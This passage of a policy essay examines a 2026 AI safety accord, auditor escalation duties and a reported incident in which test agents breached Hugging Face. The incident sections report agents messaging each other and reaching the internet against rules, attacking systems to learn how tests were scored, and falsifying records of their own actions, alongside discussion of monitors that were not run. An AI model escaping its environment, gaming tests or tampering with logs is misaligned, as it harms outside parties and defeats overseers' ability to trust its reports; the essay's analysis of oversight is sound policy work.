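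Legislators can narrow the gap by making harm to outsiders illegal. Delaware doesn't allow directors to let a company knowingly break the law, even when doing so is profitable. The SolarWinds directors benefited because there was no such violation, while Meta's leaders faced a trial over the FTC's order. A law requiring developers to report every theft of model weights, or to keep agents inside their test environments, would therefore give regulators something to enforce and directors a clearer duty to supervise.

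## How audits, purchasing rules, boards and regulators work together

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord combines internal checks, outside audits and board oversight, but gives no role to buyers or regulators.

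### Four layers and five deadlines

The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking other systems.
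2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that managers fix what the reports reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

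The accord set no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the SI Force, and agreed on the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
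| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | Which risks the controls must cover |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

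The White House wants the controls to monitor "critical areas", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, points out that the signatories have not fully defined those areas.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor who starts in December might help write the standards and then judge the company against them, the kind of conflict that auditor independence rules are meant to prevent.

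The accord has larger gaps. It sets no qualifications for auditors and no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' reports, and puts nobody in charge of enforcement. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly consultant on December 31, giving the consultant two documents to read and keeping the report secret. The accord's four layers also don't mention the theft of model weights.

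A public promise can have some legal force, because the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers about their practices. A signatory that claimed to have an auditor but had none would risk such a suit. But these promises are so vague that a company could do very little and still describe its practices truthfully.

### The case for self-policing, and against it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into models this complex, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with anyone who misused them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The vice president also prefers working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*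 (Robles, 2026).

The administration can also argue that its approach is faster. The six companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had already made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

Critics doubt that the accord's promises can change how companies behave while they are racing one another. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in that race will reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026,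 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Trump's point about complexity is a weak argument for this accord, because its outside auditors will also have to examine the models. If they can, government examiners with the same skills and access could too. The agencies he listed are also better suited to catching criminals and spies than to supervising a developer whose own test goes wrong. Such accidents are now common enough to need a supervisor. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models accessing outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

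The accord is still better than nothing. It commits companies that had no outside auditor to hiring one, and a later law could add the missing rules to the existing system.

### How a finding should reach a regulator

Under the accord, an auditor's findings are not shared beyond the board. Customers and the public are not entitled to see the audit reports, although the signatories say the four layers will give both groups confidence in the technology.

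Suppose an auditor reviewing a frontier developer finds that AI agents can reach the internet from a test environment that is meant to be sealed. Larkfield, one of the developer's customers, runs its claims agent on the same model. The deadlines below are invented, but a law or contract could set similar ones.

| When | Who learns of it | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | The engineers and the head of security | All the evidence | Stop the test and close the gap |
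| Within three days | The board committee | The full finding, with any objections from managers | Order a pause, or replace managers who refuse |
| Within two weeks, if the flaw affects them | Customers such as Larkfield | The affected versions, the necessary changes and what the auditor didn't examine | Switch off a feature, withhold payment or leave |
| At once if agents have entered someone else's systems, otherwise when the company misses a repair deadline | The regulator | The full finding, without redactions | Demand more evidence, impose a fine or order a halt |

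The engineers should learn of a flaw first because they can act fastest. Customers need to know whether it affects them, but not how to reproduce it, which would help criminals. A regulator doesn't need every minor finding.

The auditor should send the finding to the committee and the regulator directly, not through managers.

The report also has to be useful to people who took no part in the audit. According to Desai, executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who performed the assessment, whether the assessors had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. She points to a new service, offered jointly by the American accountants' association and the company behind AIUC-1, that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of an agent. An insurer would learn much more about Larkfield from the two together than from either alone. They wouldn't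 reveal a problem at the developer of the underlying model, so Larkfield's contract with that developer should require it to notify Larkfield of one.

Buyers can provide some of the enforcement that the accord lacks. If a government contract required a developer to hand over its auditor's report, the developer could lose the contract for refusing, and a false statement about the audit could lead to a False Claims Act case.

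### When financial auditors must go to the government

American financial auditors already have a duty to escalate. In 1995 Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act, which governs public companies. It works in stages:

1. An auditor who learns of a possible illegal act has to determine whether it probably happened and what effect it could have on the accounts.
2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
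3. The auditor reports formally to the whole board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company hasn't taken proper action, and this failure is serious enough to change the auditor's opinion or make the auditor resign.
4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to give its report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't remove this duty.

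The company gets several chances to act before the auditor goes to the regulator, but once the formal report reaches the board, managers have almost no time to delay.

Auditors rarely report companies to the SEC. The Government Accountability Office counted 29 of these reports between 1996 and May 2003, about four a year among many thousands of public companies. The rule may also have worked in cases that produced no report, because a company that knows its auditor can go to the SEC has a reason to fix the problem first.

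But Enron and WorldCom also collapsed during those years, so the low number doesn't reflect a lack of fraud. At WorldCom, a telecoms company, internal auditors uncovered a huge accounting fraud that Arthur Andersen had missed and so couldn't escalate. An auditor that fears losing a client can also decide that an illegal act isn't material or that the company's response is good enough.

An AI version would need a different trigger. The theft of model weights may not affect a developer's accounts for years, and a model's escape from a test environment may not be illegal. Legislators could list the events that an auditor must report, such as unauthorised copying of weights, an agent's entry into another organisation's systems, or a major finding that is unresolved after the board's deadline. A list would make it harder for auditors to justify not reporting.

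### Three checks with the same blind spot

These checks work best together when each relies on separate evidence. In a hypothetical example, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board's own adviser each miss 40% of serious faults. If they work independently, only 6.4% of those faults escape all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they rely on the same test records and miss the same faults, 40% escape.

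Most real checks fall in between. Suppose 30% of faults leave no trace in the test records, and each reader independently overlooks one in seven of the rest. Each reader then misses 40% of all faults (30% + 10%). Three readers together still miss just over 30%, because none of them can find the faults that left no trace. If one of the three, the outside auditor, runs its own tests instead of reading the records, and independently misses 40% of faults, the three together miss about 13%.

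A company may not repair every fault the checkers find, so the next table also compares a company that repairs half of them with one that a regulator pushes to repair 90%.

| How the three checks work | Faults found, out of 100 | Repaired if the company fixes half | Repaired if a regulator raises this to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 94 | 47 | 84 |
| Two read the same records, one runs its own tests | 87 | 44 | 79 |
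| All three read the same records, with separate oversights | 70 | 35 | 63 |
| All three miss the same faults | 60 | 30 | 54 |

Three identical checks backed by a strong regulator lead to more repairs (54) than three independent checks at a company that ignores half of its findings (47). The best result requires both independent checks and someone who can insist on repairs.

The accord's checks could easily all miss the same problem. Its internal team and outside auditor both assess the same "controls, monitoring, and detection" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), and the board committee relies on reports from both. Unless the auditor can collect its own logs and run its own tests, a system that nobody monitors may look safe to all three.

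### Who knew what about the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before the accord existed, so the incident is a useful test of what the accord's four layers might have caught. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, and it believed the agents couldn't reach the internet or one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the source for most of the dates below.

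| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet, although OpenAI had allowed neither | One internal OpenAI team |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashed a shared software service; security staff began to investigate and later rebuilt it | OpenAI's security leaders, who didn't know what the agents' messages meant |
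| July 8–13 | OpenAI resumed its tests; agents restored their contact with one another and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the break-in around the end of this period |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not yet whose AI was responsible |
| July 19–21 | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it told Hugging Face and then the public | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the public |
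| July 29–August 16 | METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI | METR, with access to much of the evidence |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR published their reports | The public, apart from redactions |

The first known sign came about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to early signals. The staff who fixed the software service in early July treated the episode as an ordinary security problem and closed a weakness, but the agents soon found another way to communicate.

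Some warnings apparently did reach executives. On September 29, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed staff members' security concerns months before the intrusion. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, according to Duball.

If that report is right, OpenAI had two problems. The late-May observations didn't reach the people who needed them, and better escalation rules could fix that. People with the power to act received the earlier concerns but didn't act on them. An escalation rule would have helped with those concerns only if it had sent them to someone outside management.

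OpenAI has since adopted clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is far more specific than anything in the accord, but OpenAI could weaken it without telling anyone.

### How the accord's layers would have done

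OpenAI already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in a similar test.

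An outside auditor who read only the monitors' alerts would not have found the gap, because these tests produced no alerts. The auditor could have found it in an afternoon by comparing a list of all tests with a list of monitored tests, without knowing anything about how the agents would behave. Embedded evaluators should start with routine comparisons like this.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review after the incident, according to a statement in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). An independent committee would have satisfied the accord whether or not anyone had told the committee about the warning signs in May.

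Purchasing rules would probably have done little. OpenAI reports that the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products, so most buyers had no reason to withhold payment. Hugging Face was a bystander, so its chief executive, Clement Delangue, could only ask OpenAI to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

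### What METR found, and what it couldn't examine

METR's investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One of the investigators was a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Many of the agents faced test problems that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while others refused.

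Some AI agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. It saw no sign of successful large-scale tampering, but couldn't rule it out. Auditors normally treat a computer's logs as better evidence than its owner's word. With capable agents, they also have to ask whether the system under audit could have altered the logs.

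METR had good access in some respects. OpenAI first invited METR's investigators for two days and shared about 285 transcripts. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and shared a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

It needed that access because nobody could read so many long transcripts in the time available. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. They warned that these assistants made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying and might have misled the investigators. This is a new form of the shared evidence problem, because a checker that resembles the system it checks may share its blind spots. A second analysis using another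 company's model would have been worthwhile.

The investigation's scope was a greater limitation. OpenAI set the dates, from June 26 to July 13, and excluded its own response and its planned repairs. METR therefore couldn't examine who had known about the late-May warnings or why they went no further. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

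METR disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access wouldn't have this concern, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

METR has called for broader investigations of such incidents, including whether a developer's training caused the misbehaviour and whether its planned repairs would work. These could take weeks or months and would require deep access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it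 investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after severe incidents. That would suit incidents like this one well, because the developer, like an airline after a crash, could not choose which days investigators may study.

### Lawsuits and government responses

Two groups of lawyers filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Duball, they allege that the intrusion violated California's computer crime law and that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. California's attorney general followed with a state lawsuit in November.

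OpenAI's intentions could matter a great deal in court. The security expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law usually concerns people who "knowingly" hack, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone. The state's public nuisance claim may partly avoid this problem because it doesn't require proof that OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. But what staff and executives knew in May and June could still be important evidence of whether the company ignored a danger. The state can try to obtain that evidence, which METR could not pursue.

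The federal government responded mostly with voluntary measures. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government's unpublished testing framework came out of a White House meeting with the main AI companies in early August. The accord followed in September. The EU's AI Office went further by questioning OpenAI.

All of this came after the damage. In late May, no auditor was required to tell a government what was happening in OpenAI's tests.

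### Powers that only a regulator has

A public authority can compel a company to produce evidence. An auditor sees what its contract allows, a buyer sees what the supplier agrees to show, and directors can demand anything, but only from their own company. OpenAI was unusually generous in its dealings with METR, but those dealings still left out the most awkward questions, and METR could only ask again. A state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, though legal power doesn't guarantee good answers, as California's complaint about OpenAI's replies to its subpoenas suggests.

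Only a public authority can punish a company on behalf of everyone it put at risk. Buyers can withhold payment and victims can sue over their own losses, but neither can do much about a near miss. Hugging Face might have had few losses to claim if the agents had reached its systems and stopped there. A regulator could still fine a developer for running a dangerous test without monitoring it, if the law required monitoring.

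The most important of these powers is the power to stop a company that refuses to stop. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned training run on hold, at a cost it describes as significant. A less cautious developer might have carried on. Its board could overrule its managers, but if both wanted to continue, an auditor could only resign or publish its findings, and customers could only leave. A regulator could order the company to stop, and a court could enforce the order, or strike it down if the regulator had acted unfairly.

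Those powers help little if a regulator learns of a danger too late. To learn of this one in late May, a regulator would have needed a report from the OpenAI team that saw the first signs, or from an auditor working alongside that team.
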